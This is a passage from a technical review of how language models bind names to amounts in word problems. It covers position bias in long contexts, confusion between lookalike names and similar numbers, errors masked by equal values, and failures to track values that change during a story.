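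Further training and changes to attention can reduce some of this weakness. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* found that further training on long texts reduced it in Hunyuan-A13B. *Make Position Uninformative* (2026) used a training method aimed at the problem and raised accuracy at middle positions by up to 18 points in Vicuna-7B, an older model. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) flattened the curve in Qwen3 models by strengthening attention to the middle passages, provided the researchers chose the right attention heads. Strengthening attention to all passages could make the problem slightly worse.

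*Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) found that, in texts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, Hunyuan-A13B was less reliable at retrieving information located between 30% and 80% of the way through.

### Do newer models still show it?

The effect is now small on the original kind of task. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave eight models 20 documents, one of which held the answer, and moved that document through five positions. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. With 500 questions per language, a gap of two points may be noise. Gaps were often larger in other languages, reaching 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic. These models answered without extended reasoning. Li and colleagues report that extended reasoning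 makes models nearly immune to position bias.

Isolated facts are even easier to retrieve. McKinnon (2025), in *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, planted 20 invented facts in the script of a television series, and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered all 26 questions about them correctly, even with its context window 92% full. No other facts competed with the planted ones, so there was little interference. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) comes closer to testing binding. It asked Claude for facts identified by a drug, a target and an assay, and found that retrieval was no worse for facts in the middle of the context, even with up to 97.5% of the window in use. Distinctive identifiers may let a model search by name without relying on position.

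Other tasks show no single pattern:

- *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found no consistent penalty for middle items in lists of up to ten instructions.
- In *StepBench* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash detected a missing step in a procedure most often when the gap was in the middle (81.5%, against 77.0% at the start and 74.8% at the end).
- *MGAL* (2026) found the usual dip in tasks about words and paragraphs. When models had to restore a missing sentence, most did best in the middle, apparently by following superficial cues.

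The largest recent losses in accuracy involve entire math word problems. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed problems from GSM8K at the end or in the middle of a long text of other problems. The other problems had worked solutions in one condition and no answers in another.

| Model | Solved problems, about 64,000 tokens: end / middle | Unanswered problems, about 8,000 tokens: end / middle |
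|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96% / 8% | 98% / 22% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% / 68% | 100% / 44% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 90% / 56% | 90% / 64% |
| GLM-5.1 | 96% / 98% | 100% / 64% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 98% / 98% | 94% / 80% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% / 96% | 100% / 68% |
| Kimi k2.5 | 98% / 92% | 94% / 40% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94% / 96% | 98% / 78% |

Each figure is based on 50 problems, so differences of a few points mean little. The ninth model, Qwen2.5-7B, fell from 90% to 4% accuracy with only 8,000 tokens of solved problems. In the 8,000-token tests, adding a second copy of the problem at the end brought all nine models back to within 4 points of their end-position accuracy.

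Among the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the answer to another problem in the text, compared with 22% for problems at the end. Some matches are coincidences because a long text contains many answers, but the large difference suggests that the models often solved the wrong problem or copied its answer. This resembles a binding error, except that the models confused entire problems instead of people's amounts. However, Zhang and colleagues moved each problem as a unit and did not test whether the second of four people in a short problem is harder to find than the first.

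## What happens when names look alike

Suppose a model is told that Ann has 31 apples and Anna has 25, and is asked how many Ann has. The similar names could give the lexical mechanism two matches instead of one. This is a prediction, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not vary how similar the names in their lists were.

### Resemblance in letters and in tokens

A model receives text as tokens, so names that look alike on the page may not be similar in its input. If "Ann" and "Anna" are one token each, the tokens don't show that the names share three letters. The model may still represent them with similar vectors if they appeared in similar contexts in its training data.

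Names that share tokens could cause more confusion. Suppose a model splits "Anna" into "Ann" and "a". Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so the vector at "Ann" can't contain the "a" that follows. If attention copies the name from "Ann" to Anna's amount, that amount carries the same name as Ann's. The two names can stay distinct if attention copies from the "a" instead.

"Box 12" and "Box 21" pose a similar problem for a model that reads numbers one digit at a time. Both labels contain the same tokens, so a lexical signal has to record which digits appear and in what order.

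Models might separate similar items as they process a text, but the evidence for this is indirect. *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning* (2025) measured how vectors changed when models learned to associate pairs of tokens. Pairs with a similarity of 0.55 to 0.75 moved apart, while pairs above 0.75 hardly changed. If names behaved the same way, the most similar ones would hardly separate. But the models in this study were learning to link the tokens, whereas a model tracking Ann and Anna has to keep them distinct.

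Similar names may also confuse the other two mechanisms. For the question "Who has 31 apples?", the reflexive pointer has to lead back to "Ann" and not to "Anna". The positional mechanism needs the name in the question to find the position to look up, so a similar name could lead it to the wrong one.

### When the name is missing from the text

The closest evidence from inside a model involves a name with no match. Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated the patching test with four foods, but replaced Ann with Max in the other text. The original list did not include Max, so the lexical mechanism had no entry to match.

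In the missing-name test, Gemma-2-2b-it relied on position alone, and its answers were spread over the groups around the copied position. As in the test of the reflexive pointer, a patch one layer later ruled out suppression as the cause. The result is weaker because, according to the figure caption, the test used questions about the first item in a group, where the lexical mechanism normally contributes little.

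The test suggests that the lexical signal works as a pointer that needs a matching name in the text, but it doesn't show how close the match has to be. Researchers could test this by patching in a question about Ann when the list contains Anna but no Ann. If the model answered with Anna's food more often than it answered with any one person's food in the Max test, the difference would measure how strongly "Ann" matches "Anna".

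### Splitting the lexical boost between two names

In the illustrative list of 20 people, Ben is tenth, and a lexical boost of 5 gives his amount about 98% of the probability. If one of the others were renamed Benn, the two names might share the boost equally, with 2.5 each. The equal split is an assumption, so the table also includes two alternatives.

| Boost for Ben / Benn | Benn's place | Probability of Ben's amount | Probability of Benn's amount |
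|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 / 2.5 | 11th | 49% | 40% |
| 2.5 / 2.5 | 12th | 59% | 27% |
| 2.5 / 2.5 | 20th | 77% | 1% |
| 5 / 5 | 11th | 55% | 44% |
| 5 / 5 | 20th | 96% | 2% |
| 4 / 1 | 11th | 92% | 4% |

Equal boosts of any size multiply the odds of Ben's and Benn's amounts by the same factor, so only position separates the two. When Benn is next to Ben, Ben's positional score is 3.99 and Benn's is 3.77, which makes Ben's amount only *e*^0.22, or about 1.2, times as likely as Benn's.

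A lookalike at the end of the list takes almost none of the probability, but Ben's amount still falls to 77% under the equal split because his boost is halved and his ordinary neighbours gain probability. This loss mostly disappears if both names get the full boost of 5. The prediction that a nearby lookalike does more harm than a distant one holds under both assumptions, but the size of the harm depends on which one is used. If the model matches "Ben" much better than "Benn", as in the last row, even a neighbouring lookalike causes few errors.

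The same reasoning suggests that similar names should cause less confusion at the start of a list, where the model tracks position precisely. With a spread of 1 instead of 3, the first person's amount would be about 110 times as likely as the second's, even if their names got equal boosts. All these figures are for a model that has found Ben's place correctly, so they are too optimistic if the similar name also disturbs that step.

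### Retrieval with competing keys

In the closest behavioural test, Enouen and Galhotra compared how well models with different position embeddings retrieve a value when the text contains several similar keys (the words or phrases that identify values). The design without rotary embeddings in its full-attention layers was worse than the standard design at distinguishing similar keys, but better at retrieving several targets and at answering questions about long texts.

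If two keys match the question almost equally well, a model needs another signal, such as position, to choose between them. This design relies more on lexical lookup and has a weaker positional signal. The result fits the prediction, but the comparison changed the whole architecture, not just the lexical signal. Keys can also be similar in content without looking alike.

*RULER* (2024), an older benchmark for long texts, shows that competing keys can produce binding errors. Its retrieval tasks usually pair words with numbers and hide them in essays. In long inputs, the model Yi returned numbers that belonged to distractor keys, and it got worse as the number of distractors increased. Yi also did badly at retrieving UUIDs, which are 32-digit identifiers, but in some of those failures it copied only part of the right identifier, which is not a binding error.

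Distractors that resemble the target problem don't always reduce accuracy. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) gave five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters one target problem among several distractors. Similar distractors reduced accuracy in maths problems, where they had the same topic as the target but needed a different operation. They did not reduce it in chains of linked statements, where they contained the same types of entity as the target but in a different structure. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the entities in the question, which identified the right chain. Distinctive names may therefore protect a model from distractors that are similar in other ways.

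In another test, the researchers replaced an explicit element of the target with one that the model had to infer, without making the problem ambiguous. Average accuracy fell from 91.3% to 54.4% on the chains, but only from 88.9% to 81.0% on the maths problems. Both tests suggest that the models depend heavily on explicit identifiers when they follow entities through several steps, although neither test made the names more alike.

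### One close rival or many distant ones

Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, offer a way to compare similarity with load. They model retrieval as a competition for attention. The right item has a score of at most γ, and each of *N* distractors gets a random score from a bell curve with mean 0 and spread σ. They prove that

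accuracy ≤ *a*₀ + (1 − *a*₀) · Φ(*t*/σ)^*N*, where *t* = γ + τ · log((1 − ρ)/ρ).

Here ρ is the minimum share of attention that the right item needs, and *a*₀ is the highest accuracy the model can reach below that share. The temperature τ controls how sharply attention concentrates on high scores, and Φ(*t*/σ) is the probability that one distractor scores below *t*. The formula gives an upper limit because a single high-scoring distractor is enough to draw attention away from the right item.

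If *a*₀ = 0 and ρ = 1/2, then *t* = γ. If γ is also 3σ, accuracy is at most about 99% with 10 distractors, 87% with 100 and 26% with 1,000. To keep this limit high as distractors are added, the right item's advantage has to grow roughly as σ√(2 log *N*).

The theorem treats all distractors alike, but the same argument works if one of them is a lookalike with a higher average score. Suppose Benn's average score is 2σ instead of 0. He then has an 84% chance of scoring below 3σ, compared with 99.87% for an unrelated name. By this measure, one Benn lowers the limit about as much as 128 unrelated names. A model could therefore handle a long list of distinct names and still fail on a short list with two similar ones. The figure of 128 depends entirely on the assumed scores, and real attention scores are unlikely to be independent draws from a bell curve.

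Ghaffari and colleagues hid a fact in the text of a novel and added decoys that gave different values in the same phrasing. With these decoys present, GPT-4o became less accurate as the text grew longer. In a separate test of three models at a fixed length, decoys in the same format as the target caused the largest drop in accuracy. If a decoy differs from the target only in its value, the question has no unique answer, so these experiments do not purely test confusion between lookalike names. *Unable to Forget* (2025) studied a related extreme, in which the same key repeatedly receives new values, and found that accuracy declined as the updates accumulated.

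Results for one kind of label may not hold for another, so an experiment on "Box 12" and "Box 21" would be a poor substitute for one on Ann and Anna. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, looked for the model components that carry out a task, then tested whether those components also explained the model's behaviour on a variant of the task. The variants differed in features such as syntax, the position of the queried item, or whether the text used names or single letters. The components transferred in both directions for only 28 of 101 pairs of entity-binding variants, in one direction for 70, and in neither for three.

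### When the lookalike is in the model's memory

In an early study, *ALCUNA*, Yin, Huang and Wan (2023) invented organisms by altering the properties of real ones, which they called parents. They described each new organism in the prompt and asked questions that tested whether a model could tell it apart from its parent. In one comparison, the new organism's name was either a random string or its parent's name with one character changed. The parent's name itself did not appear in the text.

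The similar names caused slightly more confusion, but Yin and colleagues describe the effect as not very large. They tested Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-13B and ChatGLM-6B, all of which are now old. The models also did poorly with random names, so the choice of name was not their main difficulty. The models confused information in the prompt with what they had learned in training, whereas a word problem about Ann and Anna puts both names in the prompt.

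Another comparison came closer to that situation by adding the parent's properties to the prompt:

| Model | New organism only | With its parent | With an unrelated organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 39.0% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Vicuna-13B | 46.8% | 35.0% | 37.2% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 41.4% | 24.7% | 35.0% |

The parent did clearly more harm than an unrelated organism in ChatGLM-6B, slightly more in Vicuna-13B and no more in Alpaca-7B. But a parent also shares many properties with the new organism, so the extra harm can't be attributed to the similar name alone.

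*When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) tested how well models match names to people in historical sources on the Mongol world. On seven items where similar spelling pointed to the wrong conclusion, every generative model got all seven wrong when it had only the names. On another five, two different people had exactly the same name, and all five models failed on every item. With more evidence than the names, one model, Sol, resolved four of those five and abstained on the last. The sample is tiny, and the task is to identify people, not to retrieve amounts. Still, the same limit applies to any lookup that relies on names alone. If two people in a word problem are both called Ann, a model can't determine from the name whose apples to count. Replacing names in a benchmark problem tests for this confusion only if the new name resembles another one in the same problem.

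### An analogy from pictures

Pictures often contain several objects of the same kind, such as a row of cars, and a model has to tell them apart by position. In *InstaBind-Lite*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) used 524 images with groups of three to six such objects. Some questions were about the colour of the leftmost car, and others were about the colour of the car next to the red one.

On average, the five open models gave an answer that belonged to another object in the group on 19.84% of all questions, and the two commercial models did so on 7.55%. For both sets of models, about 81% of these errors came from an object next to the target. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that neighbouring objects compete.

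However, the groups are so small that many random errors would also involve a neighbour. In a row of three, both wrong choices for the middle object are neighbours, as is one of the two wrong choices for each end object. Given the benchmark's mix of group sizes, a model that picked a wrong object at random would choose a neighbour about 60% of the time if errors were spread evenly over the objects, so the excess over chance is about 20 percentage points.

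This resembles the prediction for Ben and Benn that the lookalike does the most harm when it is next to the target. But neighbouring objects in a picture are usually also close together in space, so the benchmark can't separate the effect of order from that of distance. It offers an analogy for lookalike names in a text but no evidence about them.

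## What happens when amounts are equal or nearly equal

People in a word problem rarely share a name, but they may well have the same number of apples, or close numbers such as 25 and 26. Similar amounts could make a model more likely to retrieve the wrong binding. They can also hide this error, because the answer is still right or almost right. The evidence on the first effect is indirect, but much of the second follows from arithmetic.

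### Naming the person or naming the amount

If Ana and Ben both have 25 apples and the question is how many Ben has, the model answers correctly whether it retrieves Ben's amount or Ana's. The binding ID account predicts no extra errors in this case. Feng and Steinhardt define the tag as independent of the entity and attribute that carry it, so Ana's 25 and Ben's 25 should have different tags, just as 25 and 47 would.

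In the same text, the question "Who has 25?" has no single answer because two people have that amount. A model that answers only "Ana" has given half of the answer, but it hasn't confused anyone's amounts.

If Ana has 26 instead, "Who has 25?" has one right answer again, but 26 may act as a lookalike key, as Benn did for Ben. If the model uses the reflexive mechanism to find the owner, a partial match with 26 could retrieve the pointer to Ana. When the question names Ben, the model has to match names, so close amounts should matter much less.

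These are predictions, since the lists that Gur-Arieh and colleagues used did not repeat items or pair people with numbers. Repeated items would have made their patching test harder to interpret, because if two people love the same food, a model that follows the place in the list and a model that follows the name could give the same answer.

Wording such as "Ana and Ben both have 25" may also matter because it binds one amount to two people, a pattern that Bogdan and Lindsey found hard for open models. But the two people in their sentences had different roles. Ana and Ben have the same relation to 25, so mixing them up does no harm unless one of them later gives some apples away.

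### Which numbers are close for a language model

Whether 26 is a lookalike for 25 depends on how models represent numbers. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found a separate code for each digit. Their probes place a digit *t* on a circle, at the point

[cos(2π*t*/10), sin(2π*t*/10)],

so that 9 is next to both 8 and 0. The probes read every digit correctly for about 91% of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B.

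To test whether Llama uses this digit code, researchers moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325. The model output exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half, while a random replacement would succeed 0.1% of the time. The digit code therefore affects the output, but the model may also hold the number in other forms.

Levy and Geva also asked Llama which of two numbers was larger, using pairs that differed in a single digit. Accuracy was 94% when the units digit differed, 97% when the tens digit differed and 92% when the hundreds digit differed. Numbers less than ten apart were no harder to compare than numbers hundreds apart.

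Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, found that models' judgments of how similar two numbers are reflect both digits and size. They asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. Edit distance, the smallest number of digits one must insert, delete or replace to turn one number into the other, alone explained 21% of the variation in the ratings. A logarithmic distance, which for positive numbers is almost exactly 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger, alone explained 61%. Together, the two measures explained about 73%.

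These measures give different results for which amounts should look similar. The last column of the table gives the straight-line distance between two numbers, under the simplifying assumption that every digit has a circle of radius 1.

| Amounts | Edit distance | Logarithmic distance | Distance on the digit circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 and 26 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.62 |
| 25 and 35 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
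| 25 and 75 | 1 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 29 and 30 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.87 |
| 29 and 39 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.62 |

The amounts 25 and 26 are close in size and share a digit. A model is more likely to confuse 29 with 30 if size matters most, and with 39 if shared digits matter most.

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) argues that models represent numbers mainly by size. It reports that the logarithm of a number's size explains 55% to 63% of the variation in how similar the number vectors are, compared with 8% to 15% for the number of digits. But 25, 26 and 75 all have two digits, so this comparison doesn't test whether models represent which digits a number contains.

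Size alone may also be too coarse to distinguish similar amounts. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), a linear probe on Mistral-7B recovered the logarithms of numbers almost perfectly in artificial prompts, but explained only about half of the variation in those logarithms in text from scientific papers. The paper suggests that attention in the next layer could learn to use this signal, but a signal that noisy would hardly separate 25 from 26, whose base-2 logarithms differ by less than 0.06.

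Other probes recover exact values. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, modelled each number as a combination of waves. After a linear map turns a model's vector into features *z*, their probe gives every candidate number *r* the score

score(*r*) = Σⱼ *z*ⱼ · *a*ⱼ · sin(φⱼ + *f*ⱼ*r*),

where *a*ⱼ, φⱼ and *f*ⱼ are the height, shift and frequency of wave *j*. A slow wave can separate 25 from 75, and a fast one can separate 25 from 26. Across six models and ordinary sentences about subjects such as medicine and cooking, accuracy was above 80% at almost every layer they tested and above 90% at most. By contrast, when Levy and Geva tried to read the whole value from a single circle, they succeeded less than 1% of the time. Their circle held 2,000 numbers less than a fifth of a degree apart, which may be why it failed.

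Models represent close numbers differently, and this seems to hold at every model size. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that probes can recover a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 almost perfectly in models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters. Each of these remainders distinguishes 25 from 26, but none distinguishes 25 from 35. The probes don't show which part of the representation attention uses to find the owner of 25 in a list.

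### Choosing an item by its amount

A literature search found no direct test of binding with nearly equal amounts. In the closest experiment, Marjieh and colleagues asked models to choose between two test tubes. In one example, the user needs a concentration of about 785 parts per million, and the tubes contain 685 and 791. The right choice is 791, but 685 shares more digits with 785.

| Model | Chose the digit lookalike, three-digit amounts | Five-digit amounts |
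|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.86% | 47.03% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.38% | 19.04% |
| GPT-4o | 0.02% | 0.41% |

Shared digits can clearly mislead some models when they select an item by its amount. But the tubes have no owners, and the task is to judge which amount is nearer, not to find an exact match. Finding the owner of 785 in a list that contains 785 is easier. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and none was a reasoning model.

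Studies of distractors, such as the one by Gupta and colleagues, vary things other than how close a distractor's amounts are to the target's. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023) varied the size of the numbers in irrelevant sentences, but it counted a number as "in range" if it was within a factor of ten of some number in the problem or its solution. For a problem with 25 apples, 26 and 240 would both be in range.

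A direct test could give a model a list of 20 people with different amounts and ask "Who has 29?" Across versions of the list, only the amount of the person next to the right one would change, to 30, 39 or 84. More errors with 30 than with 84 would suggest that the model confuses amounts of similar size, and more errors with 39 than with 84 would suggest that it confuses amounts that share digits. Asking how much a named person has, using the same lists, would provide a control, because the neighbour's amount should then make little difference.

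### How similar amounts hide errors

Even if similar amounts cause no errors at all, they make errors harder to identify. A problem with well-separated amounts shows what is lost:

*Ana has 14 apples, Ben has 25, Cal has 47 and Dee has 78. How many more apples does Dee have than Ben?*

The answer is 78 − 25, or 53. Each kind of mistake leaves its own mark:

| What goes wrong | Working | Answer |
|---|---|---|
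| Ana's amount stands in for Ben's | 78 − 14 | 64 |
| Cal's amount stands in for Ben's | 78 − 47 | 31 |
| Cal's amount stands in for Dee's | 47 − 25 | 22 |
| Cal's stands in for Dee's and Ana's for Ben's | 47 − 14 | 33 |
| Ana's amount stands in for Dee's, and the model ignores the sign | 25 − 14 | 11 |
| Arithmetic slip of one | 78 − 25 | 52 or 54 |
| Arithmetic slip of ten | 78 − 25 | 43 or 63 |

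No answer appears in two rows, so a wrong answer is good evidence of which mistake produced it, though not proof. If Ana has 24 apples and Cal has 26, using their amounts in place of Ben's gives 54 and 52, which look like off-by-one arithmetic errors. If Ana has 25, the same as Ben, using her amount gives 53, and the grader marks it correct.

Suppose Ben has 25 and the correct answer is 53. A model uses Ana's amount for Ben's in 3% of runs, which is a binding error, and gives an answer one too high in another 1%, which is a slip. If Ana has 14, binding errors give 64 and slips give 54, so the two can be counted separately. If Ana has 24, both give 54, so all the errors look like slips. If Ana has 25, binding errors give the correct answer, and measured accuracy rises by three points although the model is no better.

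Typical arithmetic slips also depend on the model. Levy and Geva found that when Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by exact multiples of 10 or 100. With four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected a single digit of the answer. If the same holds for subtraction, a binding error is hardest to tell from an arithmetic slip when Ana's amount is ten away from Ben's. With Ana at 15 or 35, the wrong binding gives 63 or 43, each ten away from the correct answer.

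A model that writes numbers one digit at a time, as Mistral 7B does, could also fail halfway through a lookup, though this too is only a prediction. It might start with the 2 of Ben's 25 and finish with the 7 of Cal's 47, giving 27, which a grader would probably call an invented number. If Cal had 27 apples instead of 47, the same failure would look like a complete binding error.

Equal differences can also hide a binding error in a subtraction. If Ana has 14 apples, Ben 25 and Dee 36, then Dee has 11 more than Ben and Ben has 11 more than Ana. A model that is asked to compare Dee with Ben but compares Ben with Ana still gets 11. The original list of 14, 25, 47 and 78 avoids this problem because its six differences are all distinct. No two of them are one or ten apart either, so the list works for a question about any pair.

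Amounts drawn from a small range often match by chance. If four people each get a random amount from 1 to 10, the chance that at least two of them match is about 50%. With amounts from 1 to 100, it is about 6%. A benchmark with small numbers may therefore undercount binding errors unless its designers make sure the amounts differ.

Repeated amounts also raise the guessing baseline above one in *n*. If *m* people have the same amount, a model that picks an entry at random is right *m* times in *n* on questions about any of them. Averaged over questions about everyone, its accuracy is

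Σ *m*ᵥ² / *n*²,

where *m*ᵥ is the number of people with amount *v*. In a list of four in which only Ana and Ben match, this is (4 + 1 + 1)/16, or 0.375 instead of 0.25.

If errors cluster near the right group, the position of the matching amount also matters. In the illustrative list of 20 people, a model that relies on position alone retrieves the tenth person's amount about 23% of the time. If a neighbour has the same amount, the model's answer appears correct about 41% of the time. A match at the far end of the list adds less than half a percentage point. With a lexical boost of 5, even a matching neighbour adds only half a percentage point, because the model rarely retrieves the wrong person's amount.

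Written working can show whether a model used another person's amount (78 − 24 = 54) or used the right amount but subtracted incorrectly (78 − 25 = 54). However, the model's final answer may not come from that working. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) tested models with 1 to 3 billion parameters by placing a wrong number at the end of their written reasoning. When the wording presented that number as the answer, the models copied it in roughly 87% to 95% of cases. An answer that matches another person's amount could therefore come from copying the last number in the working rather than from confusing the two people.

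When Ana and Ben both have 25, the model writes "78 − 25 = 53" whichever person's amount it used. A reader can detect a mix-up only if the working names the owner of each number.

### Right answers from the wrong quantities

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, studied solutions to iGSM, a set of computer-generated problems in the style of school mathematics. Each step of a solution defines one named quantity and shows which earlier quantities it uses, so a program can compare the step with the problem. In one example, the quantities A and Q both equal 21. A step that adds A when it should add Q gets the right number, but the program still rejects it.

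The researchers trained small models of 124 million parameters from scratch, using only valid solutions with up to 15 operations. They then tested one of these models on 4,096 problems at each level of difficulty:

| | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 4,047 | 3,410 | 2,376 |
| Correct answers with invalid working | 20 (0.5%) | 256 (7.5%) | 750 (31.6%) |
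| of these: wrong input, but the same value or result | 14 | 130 | 234 |
| of these: wrong value, later multiplied by zero | 4 | 61 | 119 |
| of these: working that the program could not parse | 1 | 54 | 352 |

At 23 operations, about one correct answer in ten contained a step where the model read the wrong quantity but still got the right value. Grading only the answers would have missed all of these errors, and so would checking the arithmetic.

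One solution defines a variable *u* as 0 and later uses an undefined capital *U*. Every quantity in that problem is 0, so the answer is still correct. This is more a notation error than a binding error, because no other quantity's value entered the calculation. Another case is closer to a binding error. In the problem, one quantity is 7 more than the number of organs in each owl, but the solution adds 7 to the number of cells in each owl. Both numbers are 0, so the sum is the same.

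In a third case, two errors cancel. The model calculates 15 for a quantity that should be 6, then uses 15 on both sides of a subtraction. The difference is 5 with either value, as in the list where Dee, Ben and Ana are 11 apart.

The rates don't carry over to ordinary word problems. All arithmetic in iGSM is modulo 23, so every result is a number from 0 to 22, and two quantities often coincide. A zero also makes any product containing it zero, and about 15% of the problems have 0 as their answer. Puduppully and colleagues caution against extrapolating directly to the largest current models. They also note that written steps may not reflect the computation that produced the answer, so a wrong name in the working does not prove that the model retrieved the wrong quantity internally.

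These counts also don't show that equal values cause substitutions. The detailed breakdown covers only correct answers, and a substitution that changed the value would usually have made the answer wrong, which would have excluded it from the count. Equal values would therefore be common among the counted substitutions even if the model chose its wrong inputs at random. To find out whether the model is more likely to confuse quantities when they are equal, researchers would have to count substitutions in both correct and incorrect solutions, then compare how often the wrong quantity has the right value with how often that would happen by chance.

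## What happens when amounts change during the story

In many word problems, the amounts don't stay fixed:

*Ana has 31 apples, Ben has 25, Cal has 47 and Dee has 18. Ben gives Cal 5 apples. How many more apples does Cal have than Ben?*

After Ben gives 5 to Cal, Ben has 20 and Cal has 52, so the correct answer for how many more Cal has is 32. The text still contains the original amounts, 25 and 47, but not 20 or 52. The later sentence about the gift can't change the vectors at "25" and "47", so the model has to override the old amounts when it reaches the question.

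| What goes wrong | Working | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52 − 20 | 32 |
| Ben's amount is out of date | 52 − 25 | 27 |
| Cal's amount is out of date | 47 − 20 | 27 |
| Both amounts are out of date | 47 − 25 | 22 |
| The gift goes the wrong way | 42 − 30 | 12 |

An answer of 27 doesn't show whose amount is out of date, and an answer of 22 looks like an arithmetic error of ten. If the question asks how many apples Ben and Cal have together, the old amounts still give the right total.

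In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) use the term "stale binding" for the failure in which a model uses an old amount. This is not strictly a binding error, because Ben did have 25 earlier in the story.

### Old values as competitors

In psychology, proactive interference occurs when something learned earlier disrupts the recall of something newer. *Unable to Forget* adapted a classic test of this effect. A model reads a shuffled stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "tools: plunger" and later "tools: hammer". Each category receives between 3 and 400 values, and the model has to report each category's last value.

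Accuracy fell roughly log-linearly with the number of updates in models with 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters. Each doubling lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points, so going from 4 to 8 updates lowered it about as much as going from 200 to 400. Accuracy fell more slowly in the largest models. When all the updates to one category came before any updates to the next, accuracy stayed steady up to a threshold and then dropped to almost zero.

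With few updates, the wrong answers were mostly values from just before the last update. With more updates, the wrong answers came from further back, and at the highest loads the models also produced values that had never appeared.

Telling a model to forget the earlier updates hardly helped, and its errors then clustered on the updates just before the instruction. Inserting a question about the current values and an invented reply worked better. This made the earlier updates look like a finished task. With this reset, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well after 150 updates as it did after 30 to 45 without it.

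More updates also make the text longer. To separate these effects, the researchers kept the stream fixed and varied how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick fell from almost 100% with two categories to below 5% with 46. Length alone can't explain that drop, but this control changed only the number of answers while the number of old values stayed the same.

Guo and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by reassigning a single variable repeatedly and using unrelated lines to keep the text length constant. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect on texts without reassignments and got worse as old values accumulated. Of its 333 errors, 331 were old values of the right variable.

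### Newer models

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, repeated the test on 39 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus. Average accuracy in recalling the latest value fell from 94% with three values per category to 3% with 300. All 39 models recalled the first value better than the latest one across the whole range tested.

Models varied widely around the average. On a score that sums accuracy over all loads, with a maximum of about 188, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 170 for the latest value and o1 scored only 22, although o1 had the best score for the first value. Model size did not predict the score for the latest value. Answering with old values does not fully explain the collapse, because in 42.5% of the errors on this task the models gave no value.

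A single changing variable is much easier to track. Guo and colleagues report that when the variable had 256 old values, GPT-4o gave an old value on 32 of 36 prompts even when it reasoned briefly first, but GPT-5 and a Gemini model answered all 36 correctly. They also gave four reasoning models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 5, planning tasks whose constraints changed along the way. Each model chose the best action on 88 to 95 of 96 prompts. The remaining outputs were unusable or missing, so none were choices based on outdated constraints.

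### Why an old value can win

In the overwriting tests, the model can't tell from the name which value is current, because every old value has the same name. Guo and colleagues describe the competition between old and current values with a one-layer model in which the chance of copying a value equals its share of attention. Old values then dilute attention just as other people's amounts do in Gong's formula. If the current value's attention score is 2 higher than that of every old value, the model copies it 71% of the time when there are three old values, but only 20% of the time when there are thirty.

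Evidence from open models supports this. When Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B answered with an old value, a probe on the final layer still gave the current value an average probability of more than 80%. With shuffled labels, that probability was at most 6.4%. In Qwen, the old values' share of attention was about 19 percentage points higher on wrong answers than on right ones.

The researchers then raised the attention scores of the current value and lowered those of the old ones. Accuracy rose from 42% to 89% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 5% to 81% in Mistral-7B. It barely changed in Qwen2.5-14B, where they used the same adjustment for every text. A program had already identified the current value, so the experiment is more useful as evidence about the cause than as a practical remedy.

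### Adding an item and removing one

When a value is overwritten, the text gives the new one. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied changes that a model has to work out. Each text lists the contents of seven boxes, describes objects being added, removed or moved, and ends with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the".

Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant sentences in parallel once the question names a box. The probes suggest that it doesn't keep a running record of all seven boxes. At the last token in CodeLlama-13B, probes detected with almost 90% accuracy whether an object from the text was in the box in question (chance was about 50%), but they identified which of the seven boxes it was in less than 30% of the time (chance was about 12%). The probes also didn't find the box's earlier contents in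 earlier layers, as they should if the model worked through the changes one at a time.

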